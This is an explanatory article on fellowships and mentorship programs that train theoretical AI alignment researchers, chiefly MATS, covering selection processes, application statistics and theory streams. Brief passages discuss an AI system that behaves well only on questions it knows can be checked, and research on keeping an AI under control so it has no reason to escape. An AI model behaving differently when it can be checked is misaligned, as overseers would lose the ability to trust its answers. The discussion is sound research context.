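# Fellowships and mentorship programs that train researchers in theoretical AI alignment

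## What theoretical alignment is and what the programs offer

Theoretical alignment is research on making AI systems safe that relies mainly on definitions, proofs and arguments rather than experiments on current models. One part of it, agent foundations, is the study of what an agent is and how agents reason, hold goals and trust one another. Since 2021 a small number of organizations have run fellowships, courses and retreats to train people for this work. The largest program, MATS, has offices in Berkeley and London and now covers much besides theory. The others are much smaller. The smallest is a research group that had two people when it last sought money to hire a third.

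### One question as an example

Abram Demski, a mentor at MATS, works with his fellows on when people can justifiably trust an AI system. His stream includes a more abstract version of the question, which is when one "boundedly rational learning-theoretic process" should come to trust another. This means working out when a system that learns from experience and has limited computing power is right to rely on another such system.

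Let A be the system that must decide and B the system that offers answers, and suppose B announces a probability p for some claim X. A simple definition of full trust, familiar from the philosophy of probability, has A adopt whatever number B announces:

P_A(X | B announces p) = p, for every p.

If A had unlimited computing power, it could list every hypothesis about how B works, weigh each one against B's past announcements, and calculate whether the equation holds. Limited computing power causes at least two problems for this method. The first is that the true account of how B works may be too complex for A to represent. The usual guarantees of learning theory then no longer apply, because they assume that the learner gives the truth at least some weight from the start. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy calls this the "grain of truth problem" in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*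 and says it is why classical learning theory can't be used to analyze several agents at once.

The other problem is B's track record. A can grade B's answers only on questions A can settle alone, and A doesn't need help with those. Ten thousand correct answers to checkable questions justify trusting B on uncheckable ones only if B behaves the same way on both, and B might not if it can tell them apart.

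An answer to Demski's question would therefore need a definition of trust (perhaps weaker than the equation above), assumptions about A and B that a real system could plausibly meet, and a proof that A does well to trust B under those assumptions. An experimenter might instead pair a weak present-day model with a stronger one and count how often the weak one accepts a wrong answer. That count is informative about those two models, but theorists hope for a result that also covers systems nobody has built yet.

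Some theoretical work is closer to real neural networks. In 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) piloted the program that became MATS. The initials then stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", and the organizers loosely described alignment theory as reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. Theory is now one of seven tracks at MATS. It covers agent foundations, formal models of trust, the moral status of AI systems, and the theory behind interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. One group in the track derives the behavior of trained networks from simplified mathematical models of learning.

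### Why short programs do much of the training

Few universities offer a degree course or a standing post in agent foundations, for reasons that must be partly inferred from how researchers describe the subject. Alex Altair, in *About this wiki*, calls it interdisciplinary and "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no shared framework of concepts and methods. Altair runs Dovetail, a small agent-foundations group, and presents its agenda as a web of linked pages because a clear linear outline is hard to write. A syllabus would be hard to write for the same reason. The problems in Dovetail's *Our research agenda* also lack well-defined success criteria, since finding definitions that people can agree on is itself the task. Without such criteria, a department would probably struggle to examine students, and a hiring committee would probably struggle to rank candidates.

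No single academic department covers theoretical alignment. According to MATS, strong candidates for its Theory track have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. Theorists are also partly responsible for the field's distance from academic hiring. In 2022 ALTER, then a new Israeli charity, advertised for a mathematician to join Kosoy's research, and a reader suggested the standard job board for mathematicians. Kosoy replied in *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI* that she did not understand the academic job system and did not want to spend much effort studying it just then. One exception is Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS), which has advertised two-year postdoctoral posts on mathematical foundations for AI jointly with the Fields Institute in Toronto.

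What beginners outside universities lack most is someone to tell them whether their ideas are any good. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) says that newcomers get almost no feedback on the field's online forum, and that the main source of feedback is other researchers, whom newcomers usually don't know. Fellowships introduce them to researchers and give them money to live on. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. PIBBSS (2026) pays $3,000 a month in Cape Town and provides accommodation. Iliad's autumn 2026 fellowship provides $6,000 a month for travel and housing (*Announcing*, 2026).

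### Apprenticeship, incubation and courses

Most of the programs are apprenticeships in which a mentor, a researcher with an agenda, supervises a participant's project. Most programs call participants fellows, though some MATS mentors still say "scholar", the term MATS long used. MATS groups the work into streams, each consisting of one or more mentors with a research agenda and the fellows assigned to it. Streams of one kind make up a track, such as Theory or Empirical. Mentors and applicants rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to decide its offers. MATS promises fellows at least an hour a week with a mentor (*Summer 2026*), and Demski's default is an hour alone with each fellow plus a two-hour group meeting. Fellows who do well can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months of funded research, and roughly 80% of those who apply get one.

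PIBBSS works in the same way, except that its fellows are mostly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from fields such as neuroscience or evolutionary biology, and they agree on a project with a mentor during the interviews. Kosoy's group is a borderline case. Its 2022 advertisement was for a job, not a fellowship, and required results "with minimal or no guidance" on problems that Kosoy considered important to her learning-theoretic agenda. But when she later sought money for a third researcher, she listed training that person among the goals.

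An incubator helps participants build their own research agendas instead of joining a mentor's. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, hosted one called Refine in 2022. Conjecture argued that beginners in an apprenticeship absorb the mentor's way of seeing the problem along with the skills, and afterwards find it hard to try anything very different. It described MATS as an "accelerated PhD model" for existing agendas. Refine had a single generalist mentor who would comment on almost any approach. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to think about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, having them criticized and writing them up.

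Courses don't require original research. Iliad, an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment, runs the Intensive, a three- or four-week course that introduces the field broadly and selects participants by estimated mathematical ability. At AFFINE, a month-long seminar, participants did much of the teaching. They used an app to list the topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them. *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026) reports that the organizers told participants not to work on anything they could make real progress on within the month.

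In practice, programs mix these designs. Iliad also runs a mentored fellowship, and AFFINE had mentors who gave talks and personal guidance, and wants to assign each future fellow a specific mentor. The designs differ most in how they use senior researchers' time, which is scarce. An apprenticeship takes some of that time every week for every fellow, while a course or an incubator spreads it across more people but gives each person's work less expert attention.

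### The programs and their present state

Organized training in the subject is older than these programs. In the late 2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley where much of agent foundations began, held a summer fellows program lasting a few weeks. In the same period, AI Safety Camp began organizing teams of volunteers to work on short projects under a project lead. The camp's tenth edition ran from January to April 2025, and AI Safety Camp (2025) collects its results. An earlier project that Altair led at the camp was the trial run for the Dovetail fellowship.

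The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Program | Design | Start | Length | Size | Place | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Apprenticeship | 2021 | 10–12 weeks, then 6–12 months' extension for some | 120 fellows planned for summer 2026, all tracks | Berkeley and London | Active; autumn cohort ended 4 December, next runs 19 January–10 April 2027 |
| PIBBSS fellowship | Apprenticeship | 2022 | About 3 months | About 20 | London in summer 2026, now Cape Town | Active; present cohort ends February 2027 |
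| Refine, at Conjecture | Incubation | 2022 | 3 months | 5 | France, then London | One cohort, August–October 2022 |
| ALTER and CORAL | Employment within one agenda | 2022 | Open-ended | 2 researchers when seeking a third | Remote | CORAL now separate from ALTER, with money to about the end of 2027 |
| Dovetail | Apprenticeship | By 2025 | 10 weeks, up to a year for some | About 4–6 | Remote, for people in the UK | Applications for the 2026 round closed 17 May |
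| Iliad | Course (Intensive) and apprenticeship (Fellowship) | 2026 | 3–4 weeks; 11–14 weeks | 16 in the first Intensive | London and the San Francisco Bay Area | Active; fellowship cohorts run to March 2027 |
| AFFINE | Peer-taught course | 2026 | 1 month | 30 | Hostačov, near Prague | Second seminar planned for January 2027 |

MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* counts 631 participants since late 2021, but that figure includes people in experimental work, policy, security and other areas, so it doesn't measure how many theorists the program has trained. MATS expanded to three cohorts a year in 2026 and opens applications for summer 2027 on 17 December.

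CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is Kosoy's research group. It began inside ALTER, and ALTER (2025) announced that the team had become a separate organization. ALTER now works mainly on AI policy, and ALTER (2026) describes its remaining support for CORAL as administrative.

For its 2025 round, Dovetail had a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, and offered a ten-week fellowship with a possible extension to a full year. The following round lasts ten weeks and is open only to applicants based in the UK, according to its listing, *Research Fellowship (2026)*.

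The newest programs are changing fastest. Iliad (2026) had planned one fellowship cohort for the autumn and added three more, starting in October, November and December. AFFINE held its first seminar from 28 April to 28 May 2026. In a later fundraising appeal, it said that the second would be in January and that it hoped to start a longer fellowship.

### The case for the programs, and the doubt

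The case for theoretical work begins with the limits of experiments, which can test only existing systems. The failures that most worry researchers would come from far more capable ones, whose work people may be unable to check. MATS says it assumes that scaling up today's empirical methods will not answer some of the hardest questions about agency, optimization and trust, and that mathematical and philosophical foundations will matter a great deal once systems are much stronger. Dovetail has a nearer-term use in mind. The arguments that advanced AI threatens human survival are conceptual and offer little precise guidance beyond not building it. Dovetail's researchers believe that many parts of those arguments could become theorems, which might persuade more machine-learning engineers and give regulation a firmer basis.

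AFFINE's organizers argue that AI models are getting very good at well-specified technical problems, and they quote Demski, who says Claude 4.8 passed "some sort of tipping point" for him. They expect AI to improve more slowly at finding the right questions, and they note that people struggle to judge intellectual work they could not do themselves. If they are right, the field will need people who understand the problem deeply even when AI does most of the proving. This is a reason to train theorists, though perhaps with proofs as a smaller part of the training.

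One objection is that this work may not apply to deep learning at all. A theorem is only guaranteed to hold for systems that satisfy its assumptions. A modern AI system's reasoning comes from training on data rather than from an engineer's design, and nothing guarantees that the resulting system has stable goals, coherent beliefs or a clear boundary with its surroundings. If it lacks these properties, a correct theorem about agents that have them may be of no use to its builders.

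Theorists are aware of the gap. One of Dovetail's stated "bets" is that mathematical conclusions about safe designs will apply in practice to the systems society builds. Kosoy thinks the theory in one branch of her work may either explain why deep learning generalizes as well as it does or lead to rival algorithms with stronger guarantees. In the second case the theory need not describe today's networks, but somebody would have to build competitive AI without them. Work that starts from neural networks, like some of the streams at MATS, is more likely to apply to current systems, but its results are probably less likely to hold for other kinds.

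Timing makes the choice harder. MATS expects theoretical results to take longer than empirical ones, while Iliad justified its extra cohorts by arguing that timelines are short and people should enter the field as soon as possible. Both may be right, but slow research is hard to fit into a program of ten or twelve weeks. AFFINE's organizers think the deadlines do harm, because newcomers who must show something within months will adopt an existing framing of the problem, as only that reliably produces a result in time. The extension at MATS partly addresses this, and the program expects many of its Theory fellows to keep refining their results after it ends.

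## How MATS selects mentors and matches fellows to them

A theorist can train at MATS only if the program has accepted a mentor who does theory. MATS staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they delegate much of the judgment through what they call a "chain of trust". Advisors choose the mentors, mentors choose the fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects, with staff overseeing each step. MATS described this method in a post about its winter 2024–25 cohort and expected to use nearly the same one the following summer.

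### How advisors choose the mentors

For that winter, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. MATS asked them how many fellows they expected to take on average, and their answers added up to about 223. MATS had planned for 80. About a year earlier, its retrospective on the winter of 2023–24 had listed an advisory board among its planned changes, along with a move away from interpretability, which dominated the program at the time.

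Staff listed roughly 100 possible advisors and invited about 30 of them, of whom 12 were available. These 12 came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations. Most read only the applications close to their own field. They rated each applicant they reviewed from 1 to 10, and could add how confident they were, how many fellows the applicant should have, and whether they had a conflict of interest. The median applicant had four reviewers, and all but one, who had applied late, had at least three.

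MATS generally accepted mentor applicants with an average rating of 7 or higher. It also took some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its group of advisors had biases. Staff chose these cut-offs with the number of places in mind, so a 7 is not a fixed standard from year to year. They decided how many fellows each mentor got based on the advisors' ratings and recommendations. For returning mentors, they also considered ratings from earlier fellows and from research managers, the MATS staff who follow each project.

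MATS accepted one very prominent researcher who came forward after the time when it had expected to settle the numbers. When some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, it gave the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list, but it still filled only 77 of the 80 places.

### How theory and other neglected fields fared

A simple average could easily disadvantage theory, because most of the advisors worked in other areas. Six of the twelve worked on control and red-teaming (keeping untrusted AI systems in check and attacking safeguards to find their weaknesses), six on interpretability, and five on evaluations or demonstrations of alignment problems. Three worked on agent foundations, cooperative AI or value alignment, and only one of those worked on agent foundations. These groups overlap because most advisors worked in several fields.

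In certain neglected areas, which it did not name, MATS paid special attention to the ratings of advisors who specialized in them. If agent foundations was one of these areas, this protected theorists from a majority of advisors who don't follow their work. But it also made the outcome depend heavily on the taste of one colleague, the only specialist among the advisors, in a field where researchers disagree about which problems are worth working on.

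The results give a rough idea of how theory did. At the time, theory belonged to a track called AI agency, which covered agent foundations, cooperative AI, value learning and shard theory, a hypothesis about how trained systems come to have values. MATS accepted six of the 15 people who applied to mentor in this track, or 40%, compared with 44% across all tracks. Interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate (7 of 24), and oversight and control had the highest (11 of 18).

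Agency therefore made up 17% of the applicants and 16% of the mentors, so the safeguard may have preserved the field's share but did not increase it. The six agency mentors had ten fellows between them, while seven interpretability mentors had 18. The ratings are private, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the six would have been rejected under a simple average.

### The centralized process of summer 2026

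In earlier cohorts each stream reviewed its own applicants, so an applicant could have many interviews. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a choice of 40 mentors that led to twelve interview invitations and five offers, though this was an unusually high number. Summer 2026 was the first round with a fully centralized review.

The details come mainly from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data on a separate website, dated 10 May 2026. MATS staff almost certainly produced it, because it uses applications and mentors' ratings that only MATS would hold. One page, MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, credits some of the work to "Sanyu", and MATS lists a Sanyu on its staff who runs the application process. Mentions of a "project memory" suggest that an AI assistant did much of the writing, and some pages contradict each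 other.

The figures on MATS's website broadly agree with the analysis. MATS announced 120 fellows for that summer, compared with 126 offers in the analysis. It tells applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them, a range that includes the analysis's figure of 5.7%. The counts for each track come only from the analysis.

Selection had three stages. In the first, 2,203 people described their background and motivation and ticked the tracks that interested them. A language model rejected 212 who clearly fell below a minimum standard and recommended streams for the others. (MATS doesn't let applicants use a language model to write any part of an application unless a form or test allows it.) In the second stage, a language model scored the remaining applicants against rubrics. This stage cut the most people, and the 804 who remained applied to particular streams in the third. Each stream reviewed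 its applicants, often with interviews or a work test, and ranked those it wanted. Together, the streams ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on the waiting list.

For the Empirical track, the rubrics produced a single score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

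Mathematics counts for 7% of the total score and the two kinds of engineering for 28%, once the weights are multiplied out. The research score also depends on relevance, with full credit for research directly related to the streams an applicant had applied to, 85% for research in an adjacent field and 60% for research in a distant one. If two people each score 4 for research skills, one in a directly relevant field and the other in a distant part of pure mathematics, the first gets 2.0 points towards the total and the second 1.2. Each extra point for mathematics adds only 0.07, so the mathematician would need more than 11 extra points in mathematics to catch up.

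These weights were for experimental work, and a theory mentor may want something quite different. MATS describes a candidate's fit for Demski's stream as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Because the two are multiplied, being very weak at one greatly lowers the result, however strong the candidate is at the other, though MATS also says that someone excellent at one and weak at the other "could be an OK fit".

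Some applicants reached the third stage by routes other than the score. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, staff admitted 14 people to the Empirical pool because they scored in the top tenth on a coding test. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had got through in the usual way. The coding group is very small, but the result suggests that a cut-off based on one score excludes some people whom mentors would want. Staff admitted another 118 people based on the language model's recommendations for particular streams, and streams ranked 13 of those. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, ran a separate process.

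MATS has since simplified the process for theorists. In the winter 2027 round, according to MATS, everyone completed a general application with a 20-minute reasoning test. Only Empirical applicants then took standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Applicants for Theory and the other tracks who passed the first stage went straight to choosing streams. Theory mentors therefore probably have more influence over who gets in.

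### Theory and Empirical applicants compared

The table uses the summer 2026 counts from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Each percentage is a share of the previous stage's count.

| Stage | Ticked Theory | Ticked Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Passed the language-model screen | 600 (87%) | 1,592 (95%) |
| Reached stage 3 | 229 (38%) | 638 (40%) |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 (33%) | 147 (23%) |
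| Received an offer | 36 (48%) | 107 (73%) |
| Offers as a share of all who applied | 5.2% | 6.4% |

Theory and Empirical applicants had similar overall odds of getting an offer. The language-model screen removed more of the Theory applicants, but those who reached the streams were more likely to be ranked. Fewer than half of the ranked Theory applicants then got an offer, compared with nearly three quarters for Empirical. According to the text of the analysis, Theory had higher pass rates at most stages, but by its own counts this was true only of the ranking.

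Applicants could tick several tracks, so the columns overlap and the 36 are not all theory fellows. Of the 126 offers, 107 went to people who had ticked Empirical and 19 to people who had not. At least 17 of the 36 must therefore have ticked Empirical too, and some of them presumably joined empirical streams. Since applicants apply to streams within the tracks they chose, theory streams made at most 36 offers and may have made far fewer.

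The same problem makes it hard to tell from the waiting list whether theory streams had more good candidates than places, which matters for how many theorists the field can train. Of the 63 people on the list, 39 had ticked Theory, but at least 16 of those had also ticked Empirical and may have been waiting for an empirical stream.

The counts for stage 3 are also doubtful. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* lists 1,059 people at that stage instead of 804, and the page on special routes lists 791 Empirical applicants instead of 638. If 791 is correct, streams ranked 19% of the Empirical applicants they saw, not 23%. The pages give the same number of ranked Empirical applicants, 147, so the rates from first application to ranking, 10.9% for Theory and 8.7% for Empirical, are safer to use.

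### From an offer to a project

Most applicants who accept an offer join a stream they ranked near the top. By May 2026, 108 people had accepted offers for the summer. Of these, 66 (61%) got one of their top three choices, including 40 (37%) who got their first. Another 18 joined a stream they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a ranking. These figures cover all tracks, and a theorist has far fewer streams to choose from.

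The last step is choosing a project, and how much freedom fellows have in this varies a lot between streams. Demski discusses his current research with his fellows, asks what interests them and tries to settle on a topic by the second week. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, mentor and fellow choose the project together, taking ARC's goals into account. In one mathematical stream in London, described in MATS's *Stream overview*, fellows spend time on several problems before committing to one.

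Empirical streams choose projects in other ways. Researchers at Anthropic pitch projects to their fellows, who have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. A cybersecurity stream assigns the direction and lets its fellows decide how to pursue it. MATS says that most of its fellows define their project with their mentor in the early weeks. They then submit a proposal or research plan, which gives the program a further check on the work. Later, reviewers who don't know who wrote it use it to help decide who gets an extension.

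### How well applications predict performance

Mentors rate their fellows on skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the program's mission. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* averages these ratings and measures how much of the variation between fellows their applications can explain. In the three cohorts before summer 2026, applications explained 8% (57 fellows), 34% (67) and 26% (55) of the variation. The text gives the share as below 25% in every cohort, but two of these figures are higher.

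A quarter is still a reasonable upper estimate, because small samples inflate such figures. The analysis lists nine features for the two later cohorts. If the regressions used all nine, random numbers in their place would on average appear to explain about 14% of the variation among 67 people. The standard correction for this reduces 34% to about 23%, and 26% to about 12%.

The figures may make selection look worse than it is, because only people who got in have ratings, and they had all impressed somebody already. Similarly, height matters a great deal for getting into a professional basketball team but is a poor predictor of who plays best in one. Applications might separate strong candidates from weak ones quite well across the whole pool and still not predict which of those admitted will do best. The analysis similarly concludes that reviewers can hope to identify people unlikely to succeed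 but are largely guessing when they rank the top fifth.

Much of this may not apply to theorists. The regressions leave out anyone with a missing feature, including a score on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. Theory fellows who never took the test would have been excluded, which may partly explain why only 67 of the 106 fellows with ratings in one cohort appear in the results. Over three cohorts, CodeSignal scores predicted who got into MATS but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows.

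The score used in summer 2026 predicted mentors' choices better. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compares Empirical applicants whom a stream ranked with those whom no stream ranked, and measures how often the ranked applicant had the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. Over the whole pool the score was right 82% of the time, but that figure is partly circular because streams rarely saw low scorers and so could rarely rank them. Among applicants who reached stage 3, it was right 68% of the time. Streams also differ in what they want. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* finds that some streams ranked applicants in nearly the same order as the score, while other streams' rankings had no relation to it or a negative one.

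In May 2026, it was still unknown whether the centralized process selects better fellows, because nobody had yet rated that summer's cohort. In a test on older cohorts, a language model sorted the skills in past applications into three levels of expertise. The resulting counts explained only about 5–6% of the variation in mentors' ratings, while human reviewers' scores had explained 16–18%. The comparison is unfair to the new process because the full rubrics use applications in much finer detail than those counts do.

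### Falling acceptance rates

MATS was much less competitive at first. MATS's *Summer 2022* records 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the first full-scale program. MATS accepted every mentor who applied that summer and 33% of fellowship applicants. By winter 2024–25, it was accepting 44% of mentor applicants. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 completed fellowship applications for that winter, when MATS filled 77 places, accepting about 9% of applicants.

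MATS accepted just under half of the 115 people who applied to mentor in summer 2025, and 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026. For fellowships in summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of those who began an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. In summer 2026, 5.7% of fellowship applicants received offers, which suggests that the acceptance rate for fellows has stopped falling, although the figures don't all count applicants in the same way.

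Lower acceptance rates don't prove that fellows have improved, because a growing pool may contain more people who were never likely to get in. The number of completed applications rose from 878 to 2,210 in under two years. MATS has said that its fellows' technical ability has consistently risen, and cites mentors' ratings as part of the evidence. The ratings in MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* hardly support this. They averaged 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 over four successive cohorts. The last average is the highest, but the averages didn't rise steadily, and different mentors gave the ratings each time. If mentors compare fellows with others in the same cohort, the averages would also stay similar even if everyone got better.

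### Disputes over advisors and selection criteria

When MATS published its account of the chain of trust, it gave statistics about the advisors but withheld their names. A reader objected that nobody could audit the process from statistics alone. An outsider learns very little about the advisors' judgment from knowing that six of them work on control or that some are grantmakers. The reader wanted MATS to publish the names, which would also let the public hold specific people responsible.

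MATS replied that it had promised the advisors not to identify them without their consent, and that anonymity let them rate colleagues honestly, without fear of reprisals. It compared the arrangement to a journal, where readers rely on the editors. The critic answered that peer review was not anonymous for most of the history of science, and proposed that willing advisors make their names public.

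MATS later named ten of the twelve advisors; the other two asked not to be named. It also named five who joined for summer 2025, including Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Caspar Oesterheld, both known for theoretical work. This addresses much of the objection. Outsiders can now see, for instance, that Nanda was both an advisor and a mentor, so it matters that MATS ignored advisors' ratings of themselves. But they still can't see the ratings, so a theorist whom MATS turned down can't know whether a specialist thought the work poor or people from other fields outvoted the specialist.

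The other dispute is about what mentors look for. A critic who hires for another organization in the field argued that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of fellows finished the program unable to say why AI might threaten human survival. MATS rejected that claim but accepted that more and more of its mentors care mainly about how well someone can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. MATS thinks this change is good. In its view, the critic had noticed a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors, and many good technical mentors believe fellows can learn strategy on the job.

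The critic attributed the change to incentives. Companies that want machine-learning researchers have the most money and offer some of the most prestigious jobs, so a program that trains people for them will attract many applicants, place its graduates well and get good ratings from mentors who want the same skills. All three measures could improve while the program trained fewer people who can tell which problems matter. This seems a fair warning about the measures MATS uses, though it doesn't show that fellows have got worse. MATS also expects mentors to put more weight on strategic knowledge again as AI takes over more of the experimental work.

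The application data only partly support the critic's picture. Streams working on control favored software engineering and soft skills, but those doing empirical interpretability gave most weight to mathematics and relevant research. Among Empirical applicants who reached stage 3, machine-learning engineering skill did not improve the chance of being ranked after accounting for the other scores. That may be because screening on the central score had already removed most of the people who lacked it.

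A mentor who joined the argument had seen a recent MATS poster session and thought most of the projects were shallow. The mentor blamed this partly on career incentives, because a modest finished project helps a fellow's career more than three months of careful thought, even when the mentor would prefer the latter. For the next cohort, this mentor chose people who seemed happy to spend the whole program thinking, without feeling they had to produce something. Each stream ranks its own applicants, so theory mentors accepted by the advisors can likewise ignore engineering skill altogether, as long as the central screen hasn't already rejected the people they want.

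## The theory and agent-foundations streams in MATS

MATS was originally called ML Alignment Theory Scholars. It later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a name that also covered people who did no theory. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who ran the program, used this second name in their account of the summer 2023 cohort. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *SERI MATS*, the letters now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, though the MATS newsletter still uses the second name. Although the word "theory" is no longer in the name, MATS had a separate theory track in 2026.

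### From the whole program to one track

In the pilot, Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, mentored all the participants. He chose earlier research posts, mostly from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and criticize alignment work. Each participant picked one, explained it more clearly and extended it. The organizers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these essays that December. The task tested whether participants understood a theoretical argument well enough to add to it, which is much easier to check than whether they could come up with a new one.

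SERI (2022) advertised six mentors for summer 2022, and at least three (Hubinger, John Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong) did mainly conceptual or mathematical work. Wentworth studies whether very different minds would settle on the same high-level concepts. The temperature of a gas, for example, can be estimated from any sizeable sample, and it summarizes nearly all the information that one part of the gas provides about a distant part. If human concepts such as "tree" or "person" are like this, an AI system may well have them too, and people could look for them inside it.

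That autumn SERI announced 17 mentors for the winter cohort. At least four worked on agent foundations in the strict sense: Wentworth, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Vanessa Kosoy. By the following summer MATS had 15 mentors, and Wentworth was the only one of those four who remained. A third of that summer's 60 fellows did final projects on evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behavior, and a fifth worked on interpretability. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of final presentations involved interpretability.

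MATS doesn't seem to have planned this decline. Rocket and colleagues write that they wanted varied research bets and gave weight to agendas that might start a new paradigm, which favors keeping theorists. More likely, some theorists did not return and the supply of empirical mentors grew much faster.

The first full count of fellows by field is from winter 2024–25, when the AI agency track had ten fellows, or 13% of the cohort, according to MATS. Most of them probably did little theory. MATS's *AI Agency* lists six mentors in four streams. Andreea Bobu and Andi Peng studied how robots and other systems can learn what people want from limited feedback. Max Kleiman-Weiner worked on cooperation between AI agents and described all of his work as computational and empirical. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud mainly developed new ways to steer and modify neural networks, though they invited "theory-minded"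 fellows to develop a mathematical basis for shard theory.

The remaining mentor, Michael Cohen, was the closest to agent foundations. He looked for what he called "solutions-in-theory" to the problem of keeping control of an AI system. Such a solution must describe a system that could make long-term plans better than people can, would stay open to correction of its goals, and would have no reason to escape human control. It can't require its designers to do anything impossible, and it must define every program involved, although the programs may be too slow to run. This standard is useful because it separates proposals that are too slow from those that would be dangerous even with unlimited computing power, which faster programs wouldn't fix.

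The table compares the cohorts. The last column is a judgment based on each mentor's research, since MATS has not published a separate count for agent foundations.

| Cohort | Whole program | Theory or agency | Agent foundations in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 pilot | 1 mentor | The whole program | No separate count |
| Summer 2022 | 7 mentors, 31 fellows | At least 3 mentors | At least 1 mentor |
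| Winter 2022–23 | 17 mentors advertised | No separate count | At least 4 mentors |
| Summer 2023 | 15 mentors, 60 fellows | No separate count | At least 1 mentor |
| Winter 2024–25 | 38 mentors, 77 fellows | 6 mentors (16%), 10 fellows (13%) | About 1 mentor |
| Summer 2026 | 100 mentors, 120 fellows planned | At most 36 of 126 offers (29%) | At least 1 stream |
| Autumn 2026 | No total available | 8 streams | 2 streams |

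Agent foundations has not grown as MATS has. The program planned for about four times as many fellows in summer 2026 as it had in summer 2022, but the number of agent-foundations mentors was probably no higher than in the winter of 2022–23.

### The two agent-foundations streams of autumn 2026

Two of the eight streams that MATS listed under Theory for autumn 2026 are agent foundations in the strict sense. Abram Demski leads one, on trust between learners with limited computing power. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, leads the other.

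Ngo thinks that existing theories of agency describe groups badly, because a theory built around a single agent with fixed goals explains little about how agents model each other, threaten each other or merge. He has proposed a stream on "coalitional agency", which MATS describes as highly abstract and exploratory. Fellows can work on anything interesting, as long as they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of it. MATS's *Richard Ngo* lists recent projects by fellows. One treats a person's past, present and future selves as game players whose interests partly conflict, and another uses evolutionary models to describe circuits in neural networks.

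A third project extends "Löbian cooperation" to probabilities. The original result concerns two programs that play a prisoner's dilemma once, each able to read the other's code. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. This looks circular, and one might expect both to search for a proof forever or give up. In fact they cooperate. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate", and write □C for "C is provable". If C were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate itself. The programs' logic can follow this argument, so it proves

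□C → C.

By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, if a system proves that a statement is true whenever the system can prove it, then the system also proves the statement itself. C is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

Real agents rarely have proofs about each other. An AI system might be 95% confident that another will cooperate, but Löb's theorem, which is about provability, doesn't apply to degrees of confidence. A probabilistic version would need some condition under which high confidence in cooperation makes cooperation likely enough to justify that confidence. This problem is close to Demski's question about trust.

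### The six other theory streams

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) devotes part of its research to "mechanistic estimation", which means calculating a network's average behavior from its internal structure instead of running it on many random inputs. In the simplest case, a single unit receives a standard normal random number z and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging 10,000 random draws estimates the mean output with a typical error of about 0.006, while a short calculation gives the exact mean, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

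Later layers of a network receive inputs that are neither normally distributed nor independent, so exact formulas soon stop applying and researchers need good approximations. These could improve safety by helping to detect rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, 10,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an estimate based on the model's structure might detect it. MATS has also offered a stream in London on mechanistic estimation and on "no-coincidence principles", conjectures that a very surprising mathematical pattern always has an explanation.

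Another stream starts from a discovery about networks that learn to predict the next item in a sequence. Its mentors, Paul and Adam, are evidently Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, who made the discovery with colleagues. Suppose a hidden process has three possible states and emits a symbol whenever it moves. An ideal observer can't see the state, but can keep a belief b, a list of three probabilities. On seeing the symbol x, the observer updates it to

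b′ = bT_x / (bT_x**1**),

where each entry of the matrix T_x is the probability of moving from one given state to another while emitting x, and **1** is a column of ones. Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, so the observer's possible beliefs form a pattern there, often an intricate one. In small trained networks, a simple linear map from the internal activity recovers approximately the same pattern, although nobody trained the networks to represent it. Fellows extend this theory in order to find what they hope are the building blocks of cognition.

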